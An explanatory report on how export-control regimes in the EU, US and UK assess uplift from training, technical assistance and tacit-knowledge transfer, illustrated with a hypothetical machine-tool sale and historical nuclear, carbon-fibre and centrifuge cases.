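# Assessing indirect uplift from training, technical assistance and know-how transfer

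## What indirect uplift means and who has to assess it

Governments restrict the export of equipment that can help build weapons, and many also restrict the teaching and advice that make the equipment useful. Uplift is the increase in a recipient's ability to reach a dangerous capability, compared with what they would have managed without the transfer. The recipient may be a state, a company, a laboratory or one person. Indirect uplift comes through what people learn, through an intermediary or through a civil project, rather than from receiving the dangerous item itself.

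In a hypothetical but ordinary sale, a European manufacturer sells a precision machine tool to an engineering company abroad. The price includes installation by the manufacturer's engineers, a two-week course for operators and telephone troubleshooting. It also includes a year's placement for one of the customer's engineers at a university laboratory that works with the manufacturer. The machine is dual-use, meaning it has both civil and military or weapons uses. It can cut parts for a power station or a missile. Everything else in the contract is know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make, use, repair or improve something, whether written down or not.

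An export licence for the machine already covers some of this know-how. Under the European Commission's guidance for research organisations, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a licence for an item also covers the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it. On a plain reading, this rule divides the contract as follows.

| Part of the sale | What the customer gains | Goods or know-how | Does the machine's licence cover it? |
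|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tool | Equipment | Goods | Yes |
| Installation | A working set-up, and whatever the customer's staff learn by watching | Know-how | Yes, up to the minimum needed |
| Operator course | Routine operation, perhaps also methods for difficult parts | Know-how | Routine operation only |
| Troubleshooting line | Answers to problems as they come up | Know-how | Repairs, but not advice on making a particular product |
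| Research placement | Methods, practice and judgement | Know-how | No |

Customers pay for training, technical assistance and know-how because they need them. Many controlled goods are far less useful to an owner who lacks the related software, data, knowledge or assistance, as Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta point out in *Controls on intangible transfers of technology and additive manufacturing*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

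### The comparison inside "uplift"

The counterfactual is what the recipient would have achieved without this transfer, using the best alternatives available. Suppose the customer secretly wants to make a missile part. Its engineers would need five years to learn the work alone and three years with the operator course, so the course seems to save two years. Now suppose a rival manufacturer will sell an equally good course a month later. The uplift from the first seller's course drops to about one month, even though its content hasn't changed.

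Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California tried to establish a counterfactual of this kind by experiment. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that the laboratory asked three postdoctoral physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to produce a credible weapon design from unclassified material alone. Teaching someone what such a group can work out by itself does not count as uplift. The comparison applies only to design, because the physicists did not have to make the materials or assemble a device.

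### Technical assistance and tacit knowledge

Technical assistance is help given as instruction, training, consulting, repair or working knowledge. Its exact legal meaning varies by country. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the European Union's main law on dual-use exports, defines it broadly to include support for developing, making, testing or maintaining something, and counts spoken help as well as written. *What does “technical assistance” mean?*, a page from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), shows that the EU's sanctions on Russia use nearly the same wording. In the table, every row after the first fits the definition, including the placement, because the regulation also covers help that an EU resident gives to a visitor from outside the Union.

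Some of what the visiting engineer learns is tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that is hard to write down and is mostly learned by practice or from someone who has it. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a stricter definition from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two Edinburgh scholars of weapons technology, in which tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Explicit knowledge is whatever a person can put into words or symbols and send to a stranger as a document or file.

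### Two senses of "indirect"

Assistance can be indirect in form, when the supplier teaches, advises or repairs but hands over no weapon or component. It can also be indirect by distance, when a civil project or a third party stands between the supplier and the weapon. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. An engineer who flies abroad to coach a missile team gives help that is indirect only in form. If a seller ships a machine tool to a tractor factory and the factory's owner passes it to the missile team, the seller has supplied a good, so the help is indirect only by distance. This second case is diversion, the movement of an item or know-how from its stated use to a military or weapons use.

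Writers do not all use "indirect" in the same way. Stewart (2016), in *Examining intangible controls*, a report from King's College London, calls a transfer direct when the knowledge bears on the weapon itself and indirect when it is more general and dual-use. Direct transfer usually requires a teacher with a background in a government weapons programme. The engineer coaching the missile team is a direct case under Stewart's definition. His example of an indirect case is the scientist nicknamed "Dr Germ", who studied in Britain and then went home to work on Iraq's biological weapons programme.

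India and Israel seem to have applied some knowledge from their civilian nuclear programmes to their weapons work, according to Dennis's 2013 article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

The distinction matters because the two senses call for different evidence. If the help is indirect in form, the assessor has to find out whether the recipient will learn what is taught. If it is indirect by distance, the assessor has to judge how likely the knowledge or item is to reach a weapons programme. The research placement in the machine-tool contract raises both questions.

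### Why know-how needs an assessment of its own

Assessing a machine does not cover the training course that goes with it. The European Commission gives two reasons for treating technology as a more serious export than goods. A buyer who obtains a controlled item may be able to copy parts of it, but one who obtains the technology to make it can produce as many as they want. Goods may also be exported temporarily, whereas an exporter can almost never get technology back. A seller can stop supplying spare parts for a machine or ask to see it in place, but has no such control over a trained operator, who can teach colleagues, move to another employer and use the same skill on another maker's machine. As Bromley and colleagues note, such transfers also leave no physical evidence, which makes them hard to prevent and to prove afterwards.

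All of this assumes that the recipient has learned. Dennis collects cases in which recipients had the documents and still could not do the work. The Berkeley physicists who invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without a former member of the group. When the experimental physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Soviet scientists had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the wartime American bomb project, but still took four years to produce a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans took. Designers at Livermore, founded in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, had access to all of the first laboratory's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed.

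The last two cases are weaker evidence than the cyclotron story because they don't isolate the effect of missing skill as well. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in those four years, so much of the delay had other causes than missing skill. The Livermore designers had chosen to try new designs with novel materials, and Dennis himself counts that choice among the causes of the failures. In the cyclotron story, one experienced person determined whether there was a machine at all. This suggests that the year in the laboratory may transfer the most know-how in the machine-tool contract, even though it is the part least connected to the machine.

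Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to bring more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait, but he does not conclude that it blocks a programme. Stewart adds that tacit knowledge is specific to its setting, so someone who learned it in one application will usually need more trial and error before using it in another. For example, an operator trained to cut turbine parts would not be ready to start work in a missile factory immediately.

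Know-how can also fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped, and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes this loss of tacit knowledge in a plan for lasting disarmament, as one of the things that makes a return to weapons harder. An assessor would therefore rate a single short course lower if the recipient has no chance to practise, and a troubleshooting line higher if it stays open for years.

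Equipment can also replace skill over time. Dennis describes how PCR, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that any laboratory can buy. Training that was scarce when a supplier last assessed it may provide little uplift today, because the recipient can now buy a machine that produces the same result.

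### Who does the assessing

Licensing officers in national governments make the final decision on most transfers of controlled goods and technology. In the European Union, national authorities authorise exports and technical assistance. But an officer usually sees only the cases that somebody has recognised as a problem and referred, so much of the assessment happens earlier, outside the licensing office.

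The European Union expects exporters and providers of technical assistance to screen their own transactions for risk. A provider who knows that an item on the EU's control list is meant for a weapon of mass destruction, or for certain military uses, must notify the authority before helping with it, and the authority decides whether the help needs a licence. Companies do this screening through internal compliance programmes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, updated its guidelines on these programmes in December 2025.

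Universities have the same duty but less practice at it. The Commission lists teaching, consulting and joint research with visiting foreign researchers among the activities that can trigger export controls, and it regards the researcher as the person best placed to classify the research. That is sensible for the technology, because the researcher knows whether a method is new and what it can do. But the researcher probably knows little about who else employs the visitor. The government may have intelligence on that employer but no one who understands the method, so each needs the other to complete the assessment.

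Exporters and academics also have a conflict of interest, because exporters earn money from the sale and academics gain a collaborator and perhaps a publication. Bromley and colleagues observe that the interests of companies and regulators often coincide, since companies don't want to lose control of their technology either. Their interests diverge over duties with no commercial benefit, such as keeping records each time technology crosses a border between two sites of the same company. Because the controls rely so heavily on self-regulation, an honest but uninterested exporter can weaken them as much as a dishonest one.

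Developers of AI models are the newest assessors. A model that explains a procedure and answers follow-up questions can do some of an instructor's work, so its developer has to judge what users could learn from it. The developer assesses model access instead of a course or placement. Model access means permission to use an AI model, and it ranges from filtered public use to use with reduced safeguards or possession of the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). Unlike a licensing officer, who can ask about a named customer, the developer of a public model has to consider whole classes of users, most of whom it will never identify.

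### A ban and a promise in the same treaty

Refusing every request would break treaty commitments to peaceful exchange. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to help any other state make nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Similarly, Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids the parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly, or to help anyone make them, and Article X commits them to exchange for peaceful purposes.

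Much of the relevant knowledge has both peaceful and harmful uses. Bromley and colleagues mention that even courses meant to promote peaceful use, or to prepare responders for hazardous-materials accidents, could pass on knowledge that helps someone develop or produce controlled items. Neither treaty contains a test for when exchange becomes banned assistance. Supplier states tend to cite the ban on assistance to defend their export controls, while many developing countries cite the promise of exchange to oppose them.

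The UN Security Council has sometimes decided that a particular recipient should not receive certain training. In 2009, it called on all states to prevent specialised teaching of North Korean nationals in subjects that could contribute to that country's nuclear activities or delivery systems. For most other recipients, suppliers have to judge case by case.

### The order of the questions

The judgement is easier to make in a fixed order, because each answer narrows the next question. EU practice already separates two of the steps. According to the Commission, officials classify an item by technical criteria alone, and consider the end use and the parties when they decide whether to grant the licence.

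1. What passes? The assessor describes who will teach whom, what they will cover, for how long and with how much practice, and then finds the legal category that applies. "Training" is too vague a description for the machine-tool contract, because two weeks of routine operation and a year in a laboratory would both fit it.

2. What is missing? The assessor looks for the bottleneck, the missing input that most limits the recipient's progress, and may use a scale of technology readiness to see how far along the recipient is. Stewart's study of carbon fibre shows why a list of purchases is not enough. Chinese firms had bought equipment, acquired foreign companies and hired consultants, yet by 2016 they could make only the common industrial grades in more than small batches. Their main difficulty lay in bringing all the elements together.

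3. What changes? The assessor compares the recipient's prospects with and without the help, in time, cost or likelihood of success. The sale of a second machine may change very little for a company that already owns one and cannot run it properly, while an experienced engineer on the telephone could change a great deal.

4. What should the supplier be allowed to provide, and on what conditions? The answer can differ for each part of a package. An officer might approve the machine and the routine course, confine the telephone line to repairs, and hold back the placement until the university has explained what the visitor will work on.

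## Describing the transfer and finding the rule that covers it

The assessor first writes down who will teach, who will learn, and each person's employer, nationality and location. The assessor then records the subject and depth of the teaching, how long it will last, how much hands-on practice the learners will get, and whether they can consult the teacher afterwards. The record also includes the end user and the end use, meaning who will ultimately apply the skill and for what.

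The record for the placement in the machine-tool contract might read as follows. One of the customer's engineers will spend twelve months in a university laboratory. She will work on a precision machine every day beside two researchers and study how to correct for distortion caused by heat. She will then return to a company that makes turbine parts and keep in touch with both researchers.

Companies already keep part of this record. According to the UK government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, last updated in March 2021, inspectors ask holders of certain licences for a description of the technology and its place on the control list, the destination and recipient, the staff member who makes the transfer, and the dates. The examples do not include hands-on practice or later contact, which greatly affect what the learner can do at the end but rarely determine which law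 applies.

### Items and activities

Trade controls apply to items and activities. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide by officials, academics and industry specialists for governments designing such controls, classes technology as an item and technical assistance as an activity. Technology in this legal sense is the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed product. As Stewart points out, the standard definition mostly describes explicit knowledge, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals. A rule about activities can also cover teaching that involves no documents.

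*Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (Héau and Brockmann, 2024) describes the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 supplier states. The regime's definition of technology includes both technical data and technical assistance, and academic courses, conference presentations and individual training can all count as assistance. The regime isn't legally binding, and its members have written the definition into national law in different ways, so coverage varies by country.

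The subject of a course also has to be specific enough to a listed item for the control to apply. The UK guidance gives the example of an electronic converter that is on the control list because it works from -55 to 125 degrees Celsius. If the manufacturer makes it by the same method as an ordinary converter, that method is not controlled. Only a method specific to the wide temperature range needs a licence, and it remains controlled even if it is later used on an ordinary product. By the same reasoning, the general machining skills in the operator course are not controlled, however useful they may be to a missile factory. The control is broader for nuclear goods, covering all technology directly associated with a listed item.

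### How the American rules reach know-how

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on dual-use trade. Under BIS's *Export*, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS's *Release* covers conversation, writing and inspections that reveal controlled technology to the visitor. A factory tour can be such an inspection, and therefore an export. The company still has to start from a list, classifying the technology and then checking whether that class needs a licence for the person's country.

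A separate rule applies to Americans, wherever they are. A 2018 statute directed the president to control what "U.S. persons" do in connection with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military intelligence. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) put that instruction into the regulations. The current text, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids unlicensed "support" for these uses, including any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist them. An American engineer who coaches a foreign missile team from memory could need a licence, even without exporting anything from the United States. The requirement depends on the end use and the supplier's knowledge, although BIS can also impose it by notice.

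Military assistance comes under the State Department. eCFR's *Defense service* covers two main kinds of assistance that matter for training. One is helping a foreign person design, manufacture, repair or use an article on the US munitions list, which is covered because the article is listed. This category was at issue when American satellite companies helped review a Chinese launch failure in 1996. The other is military training of foreign forces, which is covered because the learners are military. The training can be formal or informal, and includes correspondence courses and published material.

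Whether training needs a separate agreement can depend on its depth. CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for training and military service*, a reprint of the regulation, shows that a supplier of a lawfully exported defence article may teach its basic operation and maintenance without one. The exemption does not cover intermediate and depot-level maintenance, the more demanding work that armed forces do in workshops away from the front line.

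Nuclear assistance has its own rule, 10 CFR Part 810, which the Department of Energy administers. It defines assistance in much the same terms as EU law does and lets the Secretary of Energy add other forms. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rule covers only assistance with listed nuclear activities, so a company's secrets are not covered merely because they are secret. Whether covered assistance already has permission depends largely on the recipient's country. The eCFR section *Generally authorized activities* gives standing permission for work with listed countries, and for some foreign employees at licensed American nuclear plants, as long as no sensitive nuclear technology is involved. Part 810 applies even if the supplier does not suspect a weapons purpose.

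### How the European and British rules reach it

In 2021 the European Union added a common control on technical assistance to its dual-use regulation, as Article 8, partly because the Lisbon Treaty had made clear that assistance crossing a border was an EU matter. The control applies when the assistance relates to an item on the EU list and the item is intended for certain uses. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*, lists these as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and components for military items exported without permission. A provider needs a licence if the national authority has told it of such a use. If the provider finds out for itself, it must notify the authority before providing the assistance.

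Whether suspicion alone can trigger a licence requirement depends on the country. The regulation lets member states require a licence for exports of unlisted items, including technology, when the exporter has grounds to suspect one of these uses. The list that the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published in May shows that Italy, Austria and Sweden have done so, while Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. An engineer in Milan who has grounds for suspicion may therefore need a licence to email an unlisted process abroad, when a colleague in Munich with the same grounds would not.

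According to British government guidance, the control on technical assistance covers only weapons of mass destruction and applies when the help goes to a person or place outside the UK. For unlisted goods and technology, the British version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) requires a licence once the Secretary of State has informed the exporter of a weapons use. Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a company may give controlled technology to a foreign national inside the UK without a licence, unless the technology is for a weapon of mass destruction abroad.

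| Rule | What it covers | Main trigger | Is public information exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US technology controls | Technology released abroad, or to a foreign person in the US | Listed technology, plus country or nationality | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| US-persons rule | Services by Americans anywhere | Weapons or military-intelligence use, plus knowledge or official notice | No exemption stated for these uses |
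| US defense services | Help with munitions-list items; training of foreign forces | Listed item, or a military learner | Not when used to train a foreign force |
| US Part 810 | Assistance with nuclear work | Listed activity, plus country | Yes |
| EU Article 8 | Technical assistance with dual-use items | Listed item and end use, plus knowledge or official notice | Yes |
| UK technical assistance control | Help to people or places outside the UK | Use in weapons of mass destruction | Guidance states the exemption for technology |

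### Public information and the teacher's contribution

The case for exempting public information is that a government gains little by stopping one person from repeating a method anyone can read in a library, and trying to do so would burden ordinary teaching and trade. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* accordingly excludes information available to the public without restriction, as well as whatever a university teaches in a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory.

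Governments disagree about when information becomes public, so whether a manuscript needs a licence can depend on the country it is sent from. Under the American rule, a researcher may send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author, editor or reviewer without a licence if they intend to make it publicly available. Under the British guidance, an intention to publish does not put the content in the public domain, so sending controlled technology abroad for peer review needs a licence.

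BIS also makes an exception to the exemption for files used to produce certain firearms, or their frames or receivers. If the files are ready to run on a computer-controlled machine tool, they remain under control even after someone has posted them on the internet. The exemption assumes that readers of a printed description must supply the skill themselves, but these files supply much of it through the machine, so publishing them makes the capability itself easier to obtain.

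A good teacher also adds to what is published by picking out the few useful papers from hundreds, noticing the student's mistakes and answering questions that no paper covers. American law recognises this for military training. Brown University's *Defense Services*, guidance for its academics, warns that public information, including the results of fundamental research, can form part of a defense service if a professor uses it to train a foreign military unit. The US-persons rule also seems to cover help that draws on published information, because its text states the exclusion for such information only in connection with a set of controls on chip manufacturing, not for the general ban on supporting weapons programmes.

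This is the more convincing position when the learner is a weapons programme, because the programme may lack the selection and correction that a teacher provides. It would be a poor rule for everyone else, because a government that licensed every explanation of published work would have to supervise most of higher education.

### Basic research

The exemption for research raises a different problem because the American test is openness and the European test is purpose. BIS treats research as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish such results and the researchers have accepted no restrictions on them for proprietary or national security reasons. The EU's control list defines basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. The British guidance gives the example of measuring how metals conduct electricity at low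 temperatures to understand their electronic structure.

The American test is easier to apply, since an assessor can look for a publication clause in the contract, but it can exempt a very practical project if the laboratory plans to publish. The European test would catch more of those projects, but officials and professors would have to agree on what a study is for. Stewart finds that people often understand the term poorly, and argues that this exemption bears more on tacit knowledge than the one for public information does. The exemption's vagueness matters because a visitor gets the most practice from laboratory work.

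*The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) describes a European debate over whether a publication that explains in detail how to produce a dual-use item should need a licence. Academics who objected feared that a licence requirement would harm academic freedom and efforts to encourage responsible practice in sensitive fields. Even an ordinary conference talk can take work to clear, since the speaker may have to check the audience's nationalities and whether the slides contain controlled content.

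Neither test exempts everything that happens in an open laboratory. Under the American rule, controlled technology that a company releases to researchers for their research remains controlled, even if they will publish the results. If the machine-tool maker shares its proprietary correction data with the laboratory, the visiting engineer's access to that data needs its own check.

### The Griffith case

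Sanctions can apply to a talk that all these exemptions would seem to protect. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a widely used blockchain, travelled to Pyongyang in April 2019 to speak at a conference on blockchain and cryptocurrency, although the State Department had refused him permission to go. His lawyers later described his talk as general and based on public information.

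US sanctions prohibit supplying services to North Korea without a Treasury licence. Prosecutors treated the instruction as a service, so they did not have to show that the content was secret or on any control list. They said that Griffith and others had explained how the country could use the technology to launder money and evade sanctions, and had answered questions from the audience. In September 2021 Griffith pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many US sanctions. In April 2022 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000.

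The statute exempts informational materials such as books and films. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury decided the hardest question, which is where such material ends and a live explanation for a particular audience begins. The prosecutors also alleged much more than a neutral lecture. Still, clearing a talk under export control law does not clear it under sanctions law. Under the US-persons rule in the eCFR, a BIS licence likewise does not authorise anything that another law prohibits.

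### Sorting the machine-tool contract

Suppose now that the machine is on both the American and European control lists, and that an American and a European manufacturer offer the same package. The table applies the US technology controls to the American manufacturer and Article 8 to the European one, assuming the European company has learned of a missile use in an embargoed country and the machine's export licence is still valid.

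| Part of the sale | American manufacturer, US technology controls | European manufacturer, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tool | Outside this rule; needs a goods licence if one applies | Outside this rule; needs a goods licence |
| Installation | The necessary minimum may go with the machine | The necessary minimum is exempt |
| Operator course | Routine operation may go with the machine; check any listed production methods | Routine operation is exempt; notify the authority before teaching more |
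| Troubleshooting line | Repair advice may go with the machine; check advice on making a listed part | Repair advice is exempt; notify before advising on production |
| Research placement | Possible deemed export, except for published or fundamental research | Notify, except for public information or basic research |

A company that learned of the missile use would have to go back to the authority about the machine as well, because the customer obtained it for a different stated purpose. The British guidance explicitly ties the minimum know-how to the same destination and end use as the goods. It sets no time limit, so a lawful repair line can stay open for as long as the customer runs the machine.

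If the European manufacturer knows of no weapons use and has received no notice, nothing in the right-hand column applies. Other EU controls would still apply to listed technology that staff email abroad or describe over the telephone. The placement is the part most likely to escape control, because the researchers teach in person and inside the Union. The visitor may then work beside an expert in Europe for a year without a licence, while an American laboratory would have to check the same visitor's access to listed technology from the first day.

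### What falls through

The largest gap is know-how that no control list mentions. Stewart assigned an export control status to four of his case studies, and in three of them the know-how was unlisted. In the fourth, an American professor, John Reece Roth, gave a Chinese student access to controlled information. One of the unlisted cases was an evaluation of nuclear fuel in Norway for the Brazilian Navy. Stewart placed it at level 7 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, roughly the stage of a working prototype in realistic conditions. He cautions that such ratings rest on limited public information, but the work was clearly more advanced than classroom physics.

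Governments know of gaps in the activity rules too. In a 2024 proposal, the U.S. Department of State identified certain military, cyber and intelligence services to foreigners that its rules did not control or did not describe clearly enough. It proposed a new definition of "defense service", but the old one was still in force in June 2026.

A finding that no licence is needed is therefore based on legal categories and doesn't measure what the learner will be able to do. A licence may be unnecessary because the information is public, because the learner's country is on a friendly list, because the teacher works in Britain and not in America, or because nobody has yet told the supplier about the end use. The rules also set no general threshold for hours of practice, so they can treat an afternoon of training the same as a year of it.

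The opposite error is also possible. In one example from the British guidance, a company wants a foreign manufacturer to make the outer case of a military radio. The drawings need a licence because the case is specially made for a military product, but a competent metalworking shop may learn almost nothing from them.

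## Finding out what the recipient lacks

The assessor has to examine the recipient as closely as the transfer. The metalworking shop learns little from the radio drawings because it already knows how to make a case. A shop that had never pressed sheet metal might learn a lot from them, or might be unable to use them at all.

Stewart's capability acquisition model is a simple way to find out what the recipient lacks. To make any product, the recipient needs equipment, materials, explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge. It also has to combine them, find out what goes wrong and try again, usually over a long period. Stewart draws this process as a series of rings, and the recipient moves inward with each round of attempts, from basic research at the rim to the finished capability at the centre.

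Those attempts don't appear on a list of purchases. The machine-tool customer may have the machine, the right alloy, the manual and a trained operator and still scrap its first fifty parts, because the alloy behaves differently on this machine in this workshop. An adviser who has made the same mistakes elsewhere can help the customer avoid some of them. Stewart found that even 3D printing, where a digital file can hold the whole design, requires this kind of skill. The operator has to adjust the settings for the alloy, the surroundings and the way that particular machine actually performs.

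### Technology readiness levels

Stewart uses technology readiness levels to measure how far a technology is from the centre. NASA first developed this nine-point scale in the 1970s. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. Many academics and companies already know the scale because the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme adopted it. Stewart divides transfers of tacit knowledge into three bands along the scale, and his recommendations for controlling them differ by band.

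| Band | Levels | Typical work | Controls Stewart favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 to 3 | Observing a principle, forming a concept, first proof in the laboratory | Usually none, except for technology such as nuclear weapons |
| Indirect | 4 to 5 | Testing components in the laboratory, then in realistic conditions | Visa vetting, deemed-export rules, technical assistance controls |
| Direct | 6 to 9 | Prototypes, complete systems, use in the field | Central control of the state's own experts, contact with former weapons scientists, criminal law that follows citizens abroad |

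A readiness level means little until the assessor names the end use. The Norwegian fuel tests for the Brazilian Navy fall in the direct band because they were at level 7 as work on reactor fuel. The same tests might rate far lower against a nuclear weapon, which needs quite different things. Stewart considers asking researchers to rate their work against every item on the control list, but concludes that this could be very burdensome. His alternative is to rate it only against the intended use, or against a weapons use that someone knows of or suspects. No international standard defines the levels, so two organisations may also rate the same work differently.

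*Examining intangible controls Part 2* (Stewart, 2016) applies the rating to civil nuclear research projects that Britain and India agreed to fund jointly from 2010. The Indian partners also worked on the non-civil side of their country's nuclear programme. Stewart looked at what the researchers tested and under what conditions. He gave level 3 to a study of how water turns to steam in a reactor. He gave level 4 to a project on thorium fuel because the researchers used experiments to validate a computer model. Work on strengthened steel received level 5 because the researchers had irradiated the metal in a reactor, where it would eventually have to perform.

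The ratings are rough. Stewart put another project, which used tests on real piping components from an Indian reactor, at level 3, but an assessor could argue for level 4 on the EU's wording, "technology validated in lab". British officials decided that none of the projects needed a licence, and told Stewart that virtually all were too generic to count as technology for a controlled item. But Stewart would have controlled every project he could rate, so that international nuclear inspectors would know about the research. That is stricter than the threshold of level 4 or 5 he recommends for research in general.

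A project's rating also leaves out some of what its participants learn. One of the Indian projects was about radiation damage to the metal tubes that hold nuclear fuel. According to the proposal, Indian scientists would also learn two advanced ways of examining materials with electrons and X-rays. Those methods work on many other metals, so the assessor has to ask separately what the visitors will be able to do afterwards.

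The recipient needs its own rating. A project at level 3 may be what a programme at level 8 needs if one component keeps failing and nobody there understands why. The same project would do little for a programme with no components to test.

### Carbon fibre in China

Stewart had earlier applied his model to carbon fibre. This light, very strong material is used in aircraft, missile casings and the rotors of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. China made domestic production a priority in its 2011 five-year plan. Its companies legally bought equipment, foreign firms and expert advice, but in 2016 they still could not make the better grades in large quantities.

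Specialists in the industry told Stewart that no purchase would let the companies make the best grades right away, and that they would have to improve their production gradually. An assessor with a checklist might have concluded that the companies had everything they needed, since the foreign firms presumably brought written methods and the consultants could pass on some tacit knowledge. If the specialists were right, the most useful help would have come from an engineer who had already taken a production line from small batches to large volumes.

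The case doesn't prove that a lack of skill was the only thing holding the companies back. Stewart himself lists export controls and established producers' wish to protect their methods and market share among the ordinary barriers to acquiring a capability, so some of the gap may have come from things that nobody would sell them.

Chinese producers have since closed much of the gap. By the early 2020s, companies such as Zhongfu Shenying were making high-strength grades in industrial quantities. The bottleneck had only delayed them, so an assessor who still relied on the 2016 diagnosis would overestimate how much a foreign production engineer could help.

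### The dispute over weapons programmes

Every nuclear weapons programme after the Manhattan Project appears to have taken longer than it did, even though several had documents from an earlier programme. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi draw this conclusion from the historical record in an article on nuclear weapons design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). If a written design were enough to make a weapon, countries that obtained one should have finished much faster than the country that invented it.

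The Americans themselves had badly underestimated the work. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The nuclear physics was fairly well understood from the start, and most of the unexpected difficulty lay in engineering and manufacture. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, had Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb. When he asked for 70 people, someone asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He said later that the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

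Britain is a better test of what a teacher adds, because it had experienced people as well as documents. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped to write a manual from memory. The British team still took five years to make what it had intended as a copy, and had to change the design. Its members could describe the finished product, but they had not worked in every part of the laboratory and often did not know how to make the components. Their experience evidently helped only with tasks that one of them had done before.

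Pakistan had less contact of this kind but, according to American officials, received a detailed and proven design from China. It reportedly still needed several years to master the technology, and one official remarked that even a detailed design does not guarantee success at the first attempt.

MacKenzie and Spinardi caution against reading too much into these histories. Nearly all the programmes, like the Soviet one, had to produce their nuclear material as well as design a weapon. Money and urgency also varied, and other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff. Some of the missing knowledge may have been written down in the metallurgy or engineering literature. Also, three of the four countries that moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suspect that tacit knowledge matters less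 for that step.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes, puts more weight on organisation. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) she argues that the Soviet Union and others often managed their programmes in ways that kept expertise from spreading, partly because secrecy separated specialists from one another. An assessor can therefore also check whether the knowledge of the experts a programme employs reaches the people doing the work.

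R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge design of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could stop. He supports this with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, as he explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He says the technological barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, as general manufacturing capabilities overtook what a centrifuge requires.

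Foreign technology may even delay a recipient. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco to Pakistan. Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen certain materials and dimensions. Pakistan nevertheless pursued them and gave up its own plan for a simpler machine. Kemp estimates that the design Pakistan eventually used took six years, compared with an average of two for the simpler machines that countries developed themselves.

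That comparison exaggerates the damage if weaker programmes are more likely to seek help. Montgomery believes they often are, and that those who ask for assistance tend to be poorly placed to use it. Italy and Sweden, among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, had strong engineering industries. Pakistan might have taken longer than they did whatever design it used. North Korea did better with foreign technology. It chose an improved Pakistani model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009.

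Kemp and MacKenzie disagree mainly about how quickly a country can develop tacit knowledge alone. The large bomb programmes in MacKenzie and Spinardi's history had to spend years recreating much of the knowledge through their own trials. A basic centrifuge is simpler, and Kemp's evidence suggests that competent engineers could learn to build one fairly quickly by the same method. But the state also has to know how to run a research and development programme, which Kemp accepts is difficult. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

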